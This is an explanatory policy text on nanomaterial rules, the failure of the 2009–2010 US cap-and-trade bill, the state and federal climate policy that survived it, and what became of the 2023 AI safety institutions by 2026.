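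This criticism was fair when they made it, but parts of it are less so now. In 2006 Maynard and other scientists called for instruments to measure exposure to nanomaterials within three to ten years, and for reliable toxicity tests within five to fifteen. The Austrian researchers' equipment could distinguish single-walled nanotubes from multi-walled ones and from the rest of the battery dust, the kind of measurement those scientists wanted. REACH now requires data on nanoscale forms. The complaint about production figures still holds for the United States, where 90 notifications are too few to describe a market that had over a thousand consumer products fifteen years ago.

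The growing number of codes, standards and other forms of soft regulation may have increased uncertainty, as Surber (2025) argues in *Too Enabling to Fail*, a doctoral thesis on European nanotechnology policy. In his view, Europe committed itself to the idea that safety and innovation would support each other, which made it hard to admit that they sometimes conflict.

The absence of a health disaster is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of safety for carbon nanotubes than for most products. Asbestos usually takes decades to cause cancer, and companies have made nanotubes in quantity only since the early 2000s. If long nanotubes do act like asbestos in people, doctors might only now be starting to see cases, and the protective equipment the EPA required would have been very valuable.

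The clearest case in which this work changed what people are exposed to is titanium dioxide, a white colouring that food companies had already used for decades and that contains some nanoscale particles. The EU's food safety agency reassessed the colouring in 2021, using guidance it had developed for nanomaterials, and concluded that it could no longer rule out damage to DNA. The EU banned the colouring from food the following year.

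## Why did the US cap-and-trade bill fail in 2009–2010?

People who worried about nanomaterials won most of their rules by adding clauses to laws that governments were already revising. In the same years, American climate campaigners attempted the much harder task of getting Congress to pass a single new law limiting greenhouse gas emissions across the whole economy. They seemed well placed to succeed in January 2009, because the new president, Barack Obama, had promised such a law, his party controlled both houses of Congress, and some of the country's largest polluters had joined the campaign. The House of Representatives passed a bill that June, but in July 2010 the Senate's Democratic leader gave up on it without holding a vote.

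### How tradable permits work

Under cap-and-trade, the government decides how many tons of pollution to allow each year and issues that many permits. A firm must hold a permit for every ton it emits and may trade permits with other firms. The government lowers the total over time.

Suppose a power company and a cement maker each emit 100 tons, and the government wants to cut the total from 200 tons to 140. It gives each firm 70 permits. Cutting a ton costs the power company $20 and the cement maker $60. Without trading, each would cut 30 tons, which would cost the power company $600 and the cement maker $1,800.

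With trading, the power company cuts 60 tons for $1,200 and sells its 30 spare permits to the cement maker for, say, $40 each, or $1,200 in total. Its net cost falls from $600 to nothing. The cement maker spends $1,200 on permits instead of $1,800 on cuts, and keeps emitting 100 tons. Total emissions are still 140 tons, but the cuts cost $1,200 instead of $2,400.

The government could also sell the 140 permits. If they sold for $40 each, the power company would still cut 60 tons, because cutting is cheaper for it than buying permits. Emissions would be the same, since they depend on the number of permits, but the two firms would pay the government $5,600. Most of the bargaining in Washington was about who would get the money from permits, which depends on whether they are sold or given away.

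Congress had already used cap-and-trade against acid rain, capping sulphur dioxide from power plants in 1990 with the support of President George H. W. Bush, a Republican. Emissions fell by 64 percent, and the programme cost less than $2 billion when officials had expected $6.1 billion, according to *The Too Polite Revolution* (Bartosiewicz and Miley, 2013), a history of the climate campaign based on more than 75 interviews. Cap-and-trade also didn't look like a tax, and campaigners remembered what had happened in 1993. The House narrowly passed an energy tax that never became law, and 27 of the Democrats who had supported it lost their seats the next year.

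### USCAP and the free permits

Fred Krupp, whose Environmental Defense Fund also worked with DuPont on nanotechnology, began discussing a mandatory emissions cap with the head of General Electric in 2004. These talks eventually led to the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), which was announced in January 2007 and had 32 members by the end of 2008. Five were leading environmental groups, and most of the others were large companies, including General Electric, DuPont, ConocoPhillips and Duke Energy, which ran twenty coal-burning power plants.

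General Electric joined because it made wind turbines and stood to profit from a cap. Other companies thought regulation was coming anyway and wanted to help write it. Many also hoped for a federal law that would override state schemes and EPA regulation, as universities in 1977 had wanted one national rule for recombinant DNA. The environmental groups needed Republican votes because Democrats from coal and oil states would oppose any cap. The groups assumed that Republicans would listen to business.

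Staff from the member organisations negotiated for two and a half years, much of it at a Washington mediation firm, and every decision required consensus. They published their blueprint on 15 January 2009, five days before Obama took office. It proposed cutting emissions by up to 80 percent from 2005 levels by 2050, with most of the cuts in the later years. Companies would get many free permits at first and could also use offsets, which are credits for paying somebody else to reduce emissions. The National Wildlife Federation left the coalition before publication because it wanted a stronger plan and thought it was too early to offer compromises.

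Two House Democrats, Henry Waxman and Edward Markey, turned the idea into the American Clean Energy and Security Act, or Waxman–Markey. Krupp told Waxman that the companies would be flexible about the size of the cuts if they got free permits. According to the journalist Eric Pooley, whom Bartosiewicz and Miley cite, Waxman was a little surprised to hear the industry's argument from an environmentalist. Waxman also needed votes from coal states, and he worked out the shares of permits with individual companies. Obama had promised in 2007 to auction every permit, but the bill that left Waxman's committee gave away 85 percent of them, mostly to electric utilities. The government would auction the rest and use the proceeds to help low- and middle-income households with energy costs.

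The bill would have cut emissions to 17 percent below 2005 levels by 2020 and 83 percent below by 2050, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Climate Change and Clean Energy*. It would also have required a fifth of the country's electricity to come from clean sources by 2020, though efficiency savings could count toward part of that. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth had cautiously praised an early draft, but they opposed the committee's version because of its weaker targets and its concessions to industry.

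By then the bill was nearly 1,000 pages long, and its sponsors added about 300 more in the hours before the final vote. "Hell, I barely understood the bill, and I basically wrote it," DuPont's lobbyist, Michael Parr, told Bartosiewicz and Miley. In a poll that May, only 24 percent of Americans could say that cap-and-trade had to do with the environment.

The House passed the bill by 219 votes to 212. The Clerk of the House's official list of votes, *ROLL 400*, gives the date as 26 June 2009. ProPublica's *House Vote 477* shows that 44 Democrats voted against the bill and eight Republicans voted for it. If those eight Republicans had opposed it, the bill would have failed.

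### From the town halls to the Senate

After the vote, the environmental groups took a break for the Fourth of July, while their opponents began campaigning against the bill. Republicans and conservative commentators called it "cap and tax" and said it would cost a family as much as $3,100 a year. Three days after the vote, the EESI (2009), an environmental policy institute, reported that the EPA's estimate was $80 to $111 a year. That summer, members of Congress faced angry Tea Party crowds at public meetings, and protesters called the bill's supporters "cap and traitors". The Tea Party was a conservative movement that had started in February and eventually had about 900 local groups.

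USCAP was breaking up. Caterpillar, a member that made construction machinery, withdrew its support for the bill on the day of the House vote, and ConocoPhillips came out against it because oil refiners would get too few free permits.

Passing the bill was always going to be harder in the Senate, where a minority can block most bills by refusing to end debate, a tactic called the filibuster, unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. Small states also have more influence there relative to their population. Massachusetts, California and New York had supplied 67 votes for the bill in the House but had only six senators between them.

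Barbara Boxer got a bill through her Senate committee in November 2009 by 11 votes to 1. The Democrats had enough members to pass it alone, but the Republicans boycotted the vote, a clear sign that the bill would struggle in the full Senate. Three other senators, the Democrat John Kerry, the Republican Lindsey Graham and the independent Joe Lieberman, then tried to win Republican support for a cap on emissions by offering things Republicans wanted, such as nuclear power and offshore oil drilling. In January 2010 the Republican Scott Brown won the seat of the late Edward Kennedy, leaving the Democrats one vote short of the sixty needed to overcome a filibuster. In April a BP oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, which made it much harder to offer more drilling as a concession. Graham withdrew from the negotiations. When the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, abandoned the effort in July, no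 Republican senator supported any version of the bill.

### Skocpol's comparison with health reform

The same Congress passed Obama's health reform, another huge, complicated bill that had powerful opponents and made many voters nervous. In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol argues that health reform succeeded and the climate bill failed because the health reformers had organised support across the country, while the climate campaigners had a bargain among insiders.

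Her main example is Health Care for America Now (HCAN), a coalition of unions, consumer groups and community organisations. It had $47 million over two years, $27 million of it from one foundation. It started organising in early 2008, well before the election, and contracted lead organisations in each state to handle local events and lobbying. It worked in the districts of nearly all congressional Democrats, including those who already claimed to support reform.

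HCAN's members agreed on detailed demands, above all a "public option", a government insurance plan that people could choose instead of a private one. After Brown's victory in January 2010, many Democrats were tempted to drop health reform. HCAN gave up the public option and kept pressing Democrats to pass the rest, which they did in March.

The climate campaign had more money. The head of Clean Energy Works, the groups' joint campaign for a Senate bill, told Bartosiewicz and Miley that environmentalists spent at least $100 million on the Senate alone. But Skocpol argues that environmentalists divided the work badly. Insiders wrote the bill, while advertisers tried to build general public goodwill towards it. The advertisements promised better jobs and less pollution but didn't explain what the bill would do for an ordinary family, partly because most of its benefits went to companies. Opponents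 could cite a specific cost, even if it was wildly exaggerated.

Skocpol also thinks the bargain inside USCAP favoured the companies. A company could help write a favourable bill in the coalition while its trade associations lobbied against the same bill. Krupp and the other environmental leaders had no such alternative, and they kept making concessions because demanding tougher terms in public would have broken up the coalition. Even a fair bargain might not have been enough. In many parliamentary systems, a governing party can pass a deal among business, unions and campaigners as agreed, but in Congress, committees and individual members insist on rewriting it and pay close attention to pressure from their home states and districts.

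Skocpol is persuasive on how weak the climate campaign was outside Washington, but less so on whether a climate network like Health Care for America Now (HCAN) would have saved the bill. The climate bill needed Republican votes, while health reform could pass with Democrats alone. The Senate had passed its health bill on Christmas Eve 2009, a month before Democrats lost their sixtieth vote, and they could make the final changes by simple majority. A network like HCAN might have kept some nervous coal-state Democrats behind the climate bill, but unions and community groups seem unlikely to have moved Republican senators who feared their own primary voters.

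HCAN's influence on health reform is also uncertain. Skocpol and a colleague interviewed people who had worked on the health bill in Washington, especially in the Senate, and all of them dismissed HCAN's influence. Skocpol thinks they were wrong, and insiders do tend to overrate other insiders. But that leaves her inferring HCAN's importance mainly from the order of events.

### The recession and the president

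Many environmentalists blamed the economy. Unemployment was 7.2 percent when Obama took office, and a policy that raises energy prices is harder to sell to people who fear for their jobs. Even some of USCAP's companies became less keen on cap-and-trade. Skocpol replies that health reform passed in the same recession, and that the House passed the climate bill in the middle of it. The recession therefore didn't make a major law impossible, but it may have hurt the climate bill more than health reform, since people who lose their jobs want insurance more and are less willing to pay more for electricity.

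Public concern had begun to fall before the recession, which is better evidence against the recession as the main cause. The share of Americans who told Gallup that they worried "a great deal" about global warming rose from 26 percent in March 2004 to 41 percent in March 2007, helped by Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth*. The sociologists Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins, whose work Skocpol uses, combined many polls into a quarterly index and found that concern peaked in mid-2007 and fell through 2008. Economic trends explained only a little of the change in concern. Politicians' statements and votes explained more, with Republican opposition lowering concern and Democratic warnings raising it. The campaigners took their bill to Congress when the public was already in the declining-interest stage of Downs's issue-attention cycle.

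The other common complaint is that Obama put health care ahead of the climate bill. His budget director said Obama wanted health care to be his legacy, and his chief of staff, Rahm Emanuel, told environmental leaders that the climate bill depended on how health reform turned out. In a page of talking points in March 2009, the White House advised campaigners to focus on jobs and avoid mentioning the climate. Krupp says he begged for even a one-page outline of what the president wanted in the law but didn't get one.

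Obama worked for the bill when there were votes to win. He spent days on the phone before the House vote, and took undecided members aside one by one at a White House picnic the evening before. An aide to Markey thought the bill would have failed without him. Emanuel told campaigners seeking Senate votes to "get me some Republicans", but they couldn't. Skocpol doubts that Obama would have done better with Republican senators than Krupp, who had won their votes in the past.

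Putting health care first probably hurt the climate bill mainly by using up time. Boxer postponed her bill in July 2009 because the Senate was busy with health reform, and everyone expected to return to climate in the autumn. Health reform took until March 2010. By then Brown had won his seat and the Tea Party had been active for a year. But even in the autumn of 2009, Reid would have needed the votes of all 60 Democrats and independents, some of whom represented coal states.

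### Sixty votes

Some supporters argued that the filibuster was the real obstacle. Joe Romm, a climate blogger at a Democratic think tank, insisted that 51 senators favoured the bill and that Obama could have forced it through under budget rules that require only a simple majority. There is a little evidence for his claim about the 51 senators. In June 2008 an earlier cap-and-trade bill got 48 votes to end debate, and its supporters said that six absent senators would have joined them. But everyone knew that bill would fail, so voting for it carried little political risk.

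Skocpol replied to Romm in the environmental magazine Grist that more than two dozen Democratic senators had joined Republicans in April 2009 in voting to rule out passing climate legislation by a simple majority. Many Democrats from the Midwest evidently preferred a rule that spared them a decisive vote. The filibuster did block the bill, but Democrats had helped keep it available to the bill's opponents.

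### Republicans and lobbyists

Skocpol gives most weight to the change in the Republican Party. Every year the League of Conservation Voters scores members of Congress from 0 to 100 on their environmental votes. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican was 29 points in 1990, 63.5 in 2000 and 73.5 in 2010. The League chooses which votes to score and included more on climate change over time, so its selection may explain part of the increase. But Republican voters had moved much less. From the mid-1990s to 2006, they were only 10 to 15 percentage points less likely than Democratic voters to say that the country spent too little on the environment.

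The campaigners had counted on John McCain, the Republican senator who had sponsored cap-and-trade bills in 2003 and 2005. By 2007 his environmental score was lower than that of his party's leaders in Congress. Skocpol harshly criticizes campaigners who overlooked this score, since it came from an environmental group. Their mistake is easier to understand because McCain still endorsed a cap, at least vaguely, as a presidential candidate in 2008. In 2010 a conservative radio host challenged him for the Republican Senate nomination, which gave him a strong reason to stay away from the bill.

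Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for and against the bill. Meng and Rode (2019), in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, tried to measure what difference the lobbying made. During 2009 and 2010, people could bet on whether the United States would adopt cap-and-trade, and the price of the bet gave a running estimate of the odds. Meng and Rode checked how each company's shares moved when those odds changed. If the shares rose as the bill became more likely, investors expected the company to gain from it, and if the shares fell, they expected it to lose.

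Companies with more at stake spent more on lobbying. Those expected to gain from the bill spent more in total than those expected to lose, but the losers' lobbying was more effective. According to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, Meng and Rode used a game-theoretic model of lobbying to calculate that the bill would have had a 55 percent chance of becoming law without lobbying and had a 42 percent chance with it. They valued the 13-point drop at $60 billion in expected climate damage.

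Thirteen points is a lot for one cause, but on the same estimate the bill would have had a 45 percent chance of failing even if no company had lobbied. McMahon points out in *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion* that the calculation covers only publicly traded companies, which accounted for about 86 percent of the lobbying money. It leaves out private firms and advocacy groups, including some of the bill's fiercest opponents. Meng and Rode also could not separate the effect of lobbying from that of events such as the oil spill and Kennedy's death.

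Their findings partly vindicate USCAP. If lobbying by potential losers hurt the bill, it made sense to buy them off, and Meng suggests in *Political lobbying and climate policy* that small changes in who gets the money from permits could reduce opposition further. Skocpol instead favours "cap and dividend", in which the government sells the permits and sends most of the revenue to citizens as cheques. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Republican, proposed a version in December 2009, but it came late and had no large coalition behind it. The two strategies compete for the same money, because the government can't raise revenue for cheques from permits it gives to utilities for free.

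### Bad strategy, bad execution or bad luck

Eric Pooley, who had reported on the campaign and then joined the Environmental Defense Fund, defended the USCAP coalition in Grist, writing that it was only ever one part of the plan. Campaigners had also worked with unions, religious groups, veterans and clean energy companies, but none of these alliances became as strong as USCAP, and many environmental groups with real local networks stayed out because they disliked the bill. He called this a failure of execution rather than strategy. The opportunity created by the 2008 election was also likely to be short, and there was no time to build a mass movement first.

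Pooley is right that an outside campaign existed. Clean Energy Works had about 200 organisers in 28 states, and Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection had 240 campaign and field staff for the Senate fight. But Clean Energy Works started only after the House had voted, when opponents were already filling town-hall meetings. The groups with local networks disliked the bill largely because of the concessions USCAP had made to its corporate members, so the strategy was part of the reason the campaign lacked those allies. Pooley's point about time is stronger, although HCAN managed to start organising before the same election.

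The journalist David Roberts, also writing in Grist, agreed with much of Skocpol's account but warned against treating the result as inevitable. He argued that without the filibuster, or with a recession at another time, the bill would have passed and everyone would now be praising USCAP's strategy. Abolishing the filibuster would not have been a small change, since many Democrats wanted its protection. But Roberts is right about how easily people draw a lesson from a single result. If four of the 219 House members who voted yes had voted no, the bill would have failed in June 2009, and few people would now think USCAP had ever come close.

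## What climate policy survived the failure of cap-and-trade?

When the Senate gave up on a national cap in July 2010, ten north-eastern states already had a small one for power plants, and California was designing a larger one. The EPA had also recently established a legal basis for regulating greenhouse gases under the 1970 Clean Air Act. Both state markets are still running at the end of 2026. The Trump administration has repealed the most important federal rules, and the courts have not yet decided whether it could legally do so.

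Rabe (2010), in *The Challenges of U.S. Climate Governance*, describes how much climate policy the states had adopted before Obama took office. In 2002, California passed the world's first limits on carbon emissions from new cars. Twenty-nine states required utilities to get some of their electricity from renewable sources, and 23 had committed to regional carbon markets, though most of the western and midwestern ones dropped out within a few years. None of these policies came from the campaign for the Waxman–Markey bill.

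The bill's failure may have helped the state markets. Rabe notes that the bill would have frozen them for five years if the federal market had been running by 2012.

### California and Proposition 23

Arnold Schwarzenegger, then California's Republican governor, signed the state's climate law, AB 32, in 2006. The law required California to cut its emissions to 1990 levels by 2020 and gave the California Air Resources Board broad powers to decide how.

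Opponents tried to stop AB 32 before the market opened. Proposition 23, on California's November 2010 ballot, would have suspended the law until unemployment had stayed at or below 5.5 percent for a year. Unemployment was then about 12 percent. *Cultivating a Green Political Landscape* (Biber 2013) points out that the state had reached the required level only three times since 1976, so the suspension would have amounted to a repeal. Oil companies gave 93 percent of the Yes campaign's money.

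Voters rejected the proposition by 61.6 to 38.4 percent on the same day Republicans won the US House of Representatives. It lost even in some counties with more registered Republicans than Democrats, including San Diego.

Biber argues that the climate law survived because California had promoted energy efficiency and renewable power since the 1970s, which created industries with a reason to defend it. The campaign against Proposition 23 raised about $31 million, almost three times as much as the campaign for it. This is good evidence that beneficiaries can protect a policy, but these industries had benefited from older policies, not from the carbon market, which did not open until 2013. Biber also found that a county's vote for governor predicted its vote on Proposition 23 far better than anything else did, so a state with fewer Democrats might have voted the other way regardless of how much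 its solar companies spent.

California's market at first covered 36 percent of the state's emissions, mostly from large factories and electricity, including power from other states. The board later added transport fuels and natural gas. *Carbon Pricing in the US* (Narassimhan, Koester and Gallagher, 2022) reports that by 2022 the market covered roughly 80 percent of emissions and about 500 companies and other organisations. California linked its market with Québec's in 2014. The first Trump administration sued, arguing that the link was an unconstitutional foreign policy, and lost in 2020.

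In 2017 the legislature extended the market to 2030 with a two-thirds majority that included some Republicans. Oil and gas groups that had fought the programme now supported the extension, while more than 50 environmental and economic justice groups opposed it. The new law gave oil companies good reason to change their minds, because it kept free permits for industry and stopped local air districts from setting their own carbon limits for refineries. USCAP had tried to make this kind of bargain in Washington. The bargain worked in Sacramento, where Democrats held two-thirds of the seats and industry expected to be regulated either way.

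The legislature extended the market again in 2025, this time to 2045, but the board weakened it the following May. Lost Coast Outpost's *California’s Carbon Market Changed This Year* (2026), a reprinted CalMatters report, cites an estimate by the state's Legislative Analyst that the changes will roughly halve annual auction revenue. The board also created a pool of free permits, worth up to $4 billion, for polluters that promise to invest in cutting emissions. It said it was trying to balance the climate targets against the cost of living and an uncertain economy. A former co-chair of a committee advising the state on the programme said California was now certain to miss its 2030 target of 40 percent below 1990 levels. Meredith Fowlie, an economist at Berkeley, was less pessimistic because the market still puts a price on emissions and raises money.

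That price was $32.88 a ton in November 2026, according to the Ministère de l'Environnement's *Results of the November 18, 2026 Québec and California Carbon Markets Auction* (2026). California also plans to link its market with Washington state's in 2027, which should raise prices in California and may lower them in Washington.

The market's effect on emissions is harder to measure. California's total emissions fell by 5.3 percent between 2013 and 2017, but Narassimhan and colleagues could not separate the market's effect from that of the state's many other climate rules. Utilities were already moving away from coal because of those rules, and the carbon price was too low to change much in transport or heavy industry.

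### The north-eastern power plants

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) covers only carbon dioxide from power plants. George Pataki, the Republican governor of New York, started the negotiations in 2003, and the market opened in January 2009. The states sold nearly all of the permits, whereas Waxman–Markey would mostly have given them to utilities. The states spent the money on energy efficiency, renewable power and help with electricity bills. Power generators complained about having to pay, but environmental groups and large industrial users of electricity liked the efficiency programmes.

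For years the cap was too loose to have much effect. In September 2011 the states sold less than 18 percent of the permits on offer, at the minimum price of $1.89, according to *10 States Complete 13th Regional Auction of CO2 Allowances* (2011). The recession and better efficiency had reduced demand, so the states later cut the cap from 165 million tons to 91 million.

Power-sector emissions in the RGGI states fell by 60 percent between 2009 and 2021. Narassimhan and colleagues think the carbon market contributed, partly by leading investors to believe that high-carbon plants had no future, but they also credit other policies. Cheap natural gas was also replacing coal in states without a carbon market, so RGGI probably caused only a modest part of the fall.

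Permits have recently become expensive, rising from $22.25 in September 2025 (RGGI, 2025). The states keep a reserve of extra permits to sell when the price passes a set level, $18.22 in 2026, but buyers took the whole reserve in March. In June the price reached $35, and total revenue since the first auction passed $11.4 billion (RGGI, 2026). Aton (2026) reported in *A Goldilocks moment for RGGI?* that many supporters were relieved because they had feared an even higher price. By September the price was $37.65, and a single auction raised more than $1 billion for the first time, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative's September auction raises over $1 billion* (Courtin, Goodman and Brindle, 2026).

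High permit prices make the cap more effective but also more likely to annoy people who pay electricity bills. The states have already agreed to make more permits available from 2027 if prices are high, and they are considering other ways to keep electricity affordable.

States have also joined and left, usually when a new party won the governorship. Governor Chris Christie, a Republican, took New Jersey out in 2011, and a Democratic successor brought it back in 2020. Virginia joined in 2021, left under a Republican governor at the end of 2023 and rejoined under a Democrat on 1 July 2026, bringing the membership to eleven. Pennsylvania is an exception. A Democratic governor tried to join without the Republican legislature's consent, but a court blocked him. His successor, also a Democrat, abandoned the attempt in November 2025 in order to settle a budget dispute.

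Spending the revenue on households did not stop hostile governors from withdrawing their states. But no single governor could close the whole market, so New Jersey and Virginia had something to rejoin. If a president or Congress had abolished a national programme, states would have had no market to rejoin.

### Regulating under the Clean Air Act

The federal rules began when Massachusetts and other states sued the EPA for refusing to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. In April 2007 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that these gases were air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. The EPA therefore had to decide whether they endangered public health or welfare. If it found that they did, it had to regulate emissions from vehicles. The agency issued its endangerment finding in December 2009, while the Senate was still considering cap-and-trade.

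This separate route to climate policy began while George W. Bush was president. It became more important after Waxman–Markey failed, because Obama turned to rules he could issue without Congress.

The rules for cars came first. In May 2009 the Obama administration reached an agreement on national standards modelled on California's, and the first federal greenhouse gas limits applied to 2012 models. Trump loosened the limits in 2020 and Biden tightened them again.

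Power plants were harder to regulate. Obama's Clean Power Plan of 2015 aimed to cut their emissions to 32 percent below 2005 levels by 2030, partly by getting utilities to generate less electricity from coal and more from gas, wind and solar. The Supreme Court suspended the plan in February 2016, before it took effect. In June 2022, in *West Virginia v. EPA*, the court ruled six to three that Congress had not clearly authorised the EPA to make the industry switch fuels in this way. The agency could still require individual plants to run more cleanly.

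The industry reached the plan's 2030 target in 2019 anyway, mostly because gas and renewable power had become cheap. So the plan's defeat in court affected emissions in those years less than it affected what the EPA could do later. The Biden administration's replacement rule, issued in 2024, was limited to equipment at individual plants. It would have required coal plants due to keep running after 2038 to capture 90 percent of their carbon dioxide.

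On 12 February 2026 the EPA rescinded the endangerment finding for vehicles, along with the federal greenhouse gas limits on cars and trucks. Trump's first administration had left the finding in place. By September the EPA had also repealed the 2024 guidelines for many coal- and gas-fired steam plants, but some federal limits on power plants' carbon emissions remained. The Environmental Defense Fund, which opposes the repeal, estimated that it could add about 7.5 billion tons of carbon dioxide by 2047.

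Health and environmental groups and many states have challenged both decisions in the federal appeals court in Washington, but neither challenge has restored the rules so far. Jones (2026), in *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*, reported that the endangerment case was still pending on 19 November.

The court's timetable could decide the outcome. Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) complained that the court told the parties in April to finish their procedural arguments before it would schedule the main ones, and still had not set a schedule by mid-August. Menton (2026), in *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*, suspects the judges of stalling so that a Democratic president could reverse the repeal in 2029. Both blogs support the repeal, and courts are often slow without any such motive. But Menton is right that if the Supreme Court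 rules during Trump's term that the Clean Air Act gives the EPA no power over greenhouse gases from vehicles, the next president will not be able to restore the limits without a new law from Congress.

The repeal has also created a problem for oil companies, because federal regulation may have been protecting them from lawsuits. Boulder, Colorado, is suing ExxonMobil and Suncor for climate damage under state law, and the companies told the Supreme Court in October that federal law, including the Clean Air Act, blocks such claims. The Justice Department supports them, arguing that the Act makes the EPA the main national regulator of greenhouse gases. Yet the EPA justified its February repeal by saying that the Act gave it no such role. Chemnick (2026), in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump’s next climate rollback*, suggests that the government may have delayed the power-plant repeal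 because of this conflict, though it did not wait for the hearing.

### From caps to subsidies

By 2019 many climate campaigners had stopped asking for a carbon price. That year's Green New Deal resolution in the House proposed a programme of public investment and jobs and did not mention a carbon price. By 2021, however, two business groups that had opposed Waxman–Markey, the American Petroleum Institute and the US Chamber of Commerce, said they supported some form of carbon pricing. Some of this support was insincere, since an ExxonMobil lobbyist was secretly recorded admitting that a carbon tax was "not going to happen".

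Congress chose subsidies in the Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022, which gave tax credits to, among others, people who bought electric cars or solar panels, companies that made batteries, and producers of wind, solar and nuclear power. Its sponsors put the energy and climate spending at $369 billion over ten years, but most of the credits had no limit on the total paid out, so the cost depended on how many people and companies claimed them.

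Subsidies had two political advantages over a cap. Their benefits went to identifiable people, while their costs were hard to see within the federal budget. And because the Inflation Reduction Act dealt with taxes and spending, Democrats could pass it by simple majority, an approach many of their senators had rejected for cap-and-trade. It passed the Senate by 51 votes to 50, with no Republican support. The decisive Democratic vote came from Joe Manchin of West Virginia, who had opposed cap-and-trade and shot a copy of the bill with a rifle in a 2010 campaign advertisement.

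The 2022 law owed little to USCAP. Democrats had learned something from the 2010 defeat of a bill whose costs were easier to explain than its benefits, but the law also needed a new president, a new Senate majority and a decade of large falls in the price of wind turbines, solar panels and batteries.

The Inflation Reduction Act's energy credits were a good test of the idea that a policy lasts if it creates beneficiaries. Companies announced factories across the country, most of the investment went to Republican congressional districts, and 21 House Republicans publicly defended the credits in March 2025. Four months later, Congress cut many of the credits in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's main tax law. Nearly all of the 21 voted for the bill. It passed the House 218 to 214, so two more Republican votes against it could have stopped it.

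They had reasons to give way. The same law prevented a large tax increase and contained most of what Trump wanted from Congress, so voting against it to save a solar credit would have been politically risky. Many of the new factories had not opened yet and employed nobody. The credits were also less than three years old, and the party that had passed them alone no longer controlled Congress, which Patashnik and Zelizer would consider a danger sign for a policy's survival.

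The cuts were uneven. The credit for electric cars ended on 30 September 2025 and the one for home solar panels at the end of that year. Wind and solar farms can qualify if construction began by 4 July 2026 or if they are running by the end of 2027. Republican senators from Iowa, which gets more than half its electricity from wind, helped win the twelve-month grace period for starting construction. Credits for nuclear power, geothermal power, large batteries and carbon capture mostly survived, though with new restrictions on Chinese suppliers.

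Having beneficiaries therefore helped a policy survive, but it mattered a great deal who they were. Nuclear operators and oil companies interested in carbon capture had allies in the party now in power. Prospective electric-car buyers were scattered across the country and unorganised. The credits also cost the Treasury money, so cutting them helped to pay for tax cuts. Carbon markets, by contrast, raise money, so a governor who leaves RGGI has to find another way to pay for the programmes it funded.

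## How much of the 2023 AI safety agenda was still in place when attention returned in 2026?

Most of the main products of the 2023 surge still existed when attention returned. The exception was Biden's executive order, the only one that had legally required American companies to do anything.

| Product of 2023 | What became of it | Legal force over companies |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute | Became CAISI in June 2025 and got another new name in autumn 2026 | None |
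| UK AI Safety Institute | Became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 | None |
| Biden's executive order | Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Had required reports on the largest models |
| Companies' promises to the White House | Faded without a formal end; a 2026 accord covers some of the same ground | None |
| Companies' safety frameworks | Companies still publish and revise them | Large developers must now publish one under Californian law |
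| Summit series | Continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi | None |
| International scientific report | Second full edition came out in February 2026 | None |

The British institute did best. Ministers renamed it and took bias off its list of subjects, but it went on testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Its annual budget is about eight times the $10 million that its American counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The summits also continued, but their hosts gradually moved the focus away from safety, and the February 2026 meeting in New Delhi was called an "AI Impact Summit".

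A safety framework is a document in which a company sets out which capabilities it would consider dangerous and what it would do if a model had them. Anthropic voluntarily published the first in September 2023. Frameworks were among the weaker products of the surge, because a company can rewrite its own whenever it likes. But in 2025 California, where most large developers are based, passed a law requiring them to publish a framework and follow it. New York has also legislated on frontier models, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes. In the EU, developers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since August 2025 under the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, well before the surge.

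### The American institute

CAISI no longer has the word "safety" in its name, but it has kept testing models. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. NIST, its parent agency, also lists an agreement to help the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, evaluate AI.

That same month, Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, started as director of CAISI on a Monday and was gone by Thursday. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the Commerce Department had picked somebody else while Burns was still completing the hiring formalities. According to Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), which relays a *Washington Post* report, the White House forced Burns out because officials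 disliked that he had worked at Anthropic, which was then in a bitter dispute with the administration. The second account explains more, since Commerce said only that it had decided to go in another direction.

His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). The director of NIST has overseen the centre since then.

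CAISI also stopped publishing its evaluations. In June the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that it had been ordered to stop (Budd, 2026), and his office called for publication to resume, but it had not resumed by November. By then the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its officials had been told to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials interviewed by the Associated Press. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House.

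Some critics fear that the White House will soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Both could happen, but while the centre publishes nothing, its evaluations are not much use to anyone outside the government.

The centre's defenders include Budd and OpenAI. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, even though its own models are among those the centre exists to test. Despite their support, the centre still has no permanent director and hasn't got its publications back.

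### Mythos and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company decided not to release it to the public. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

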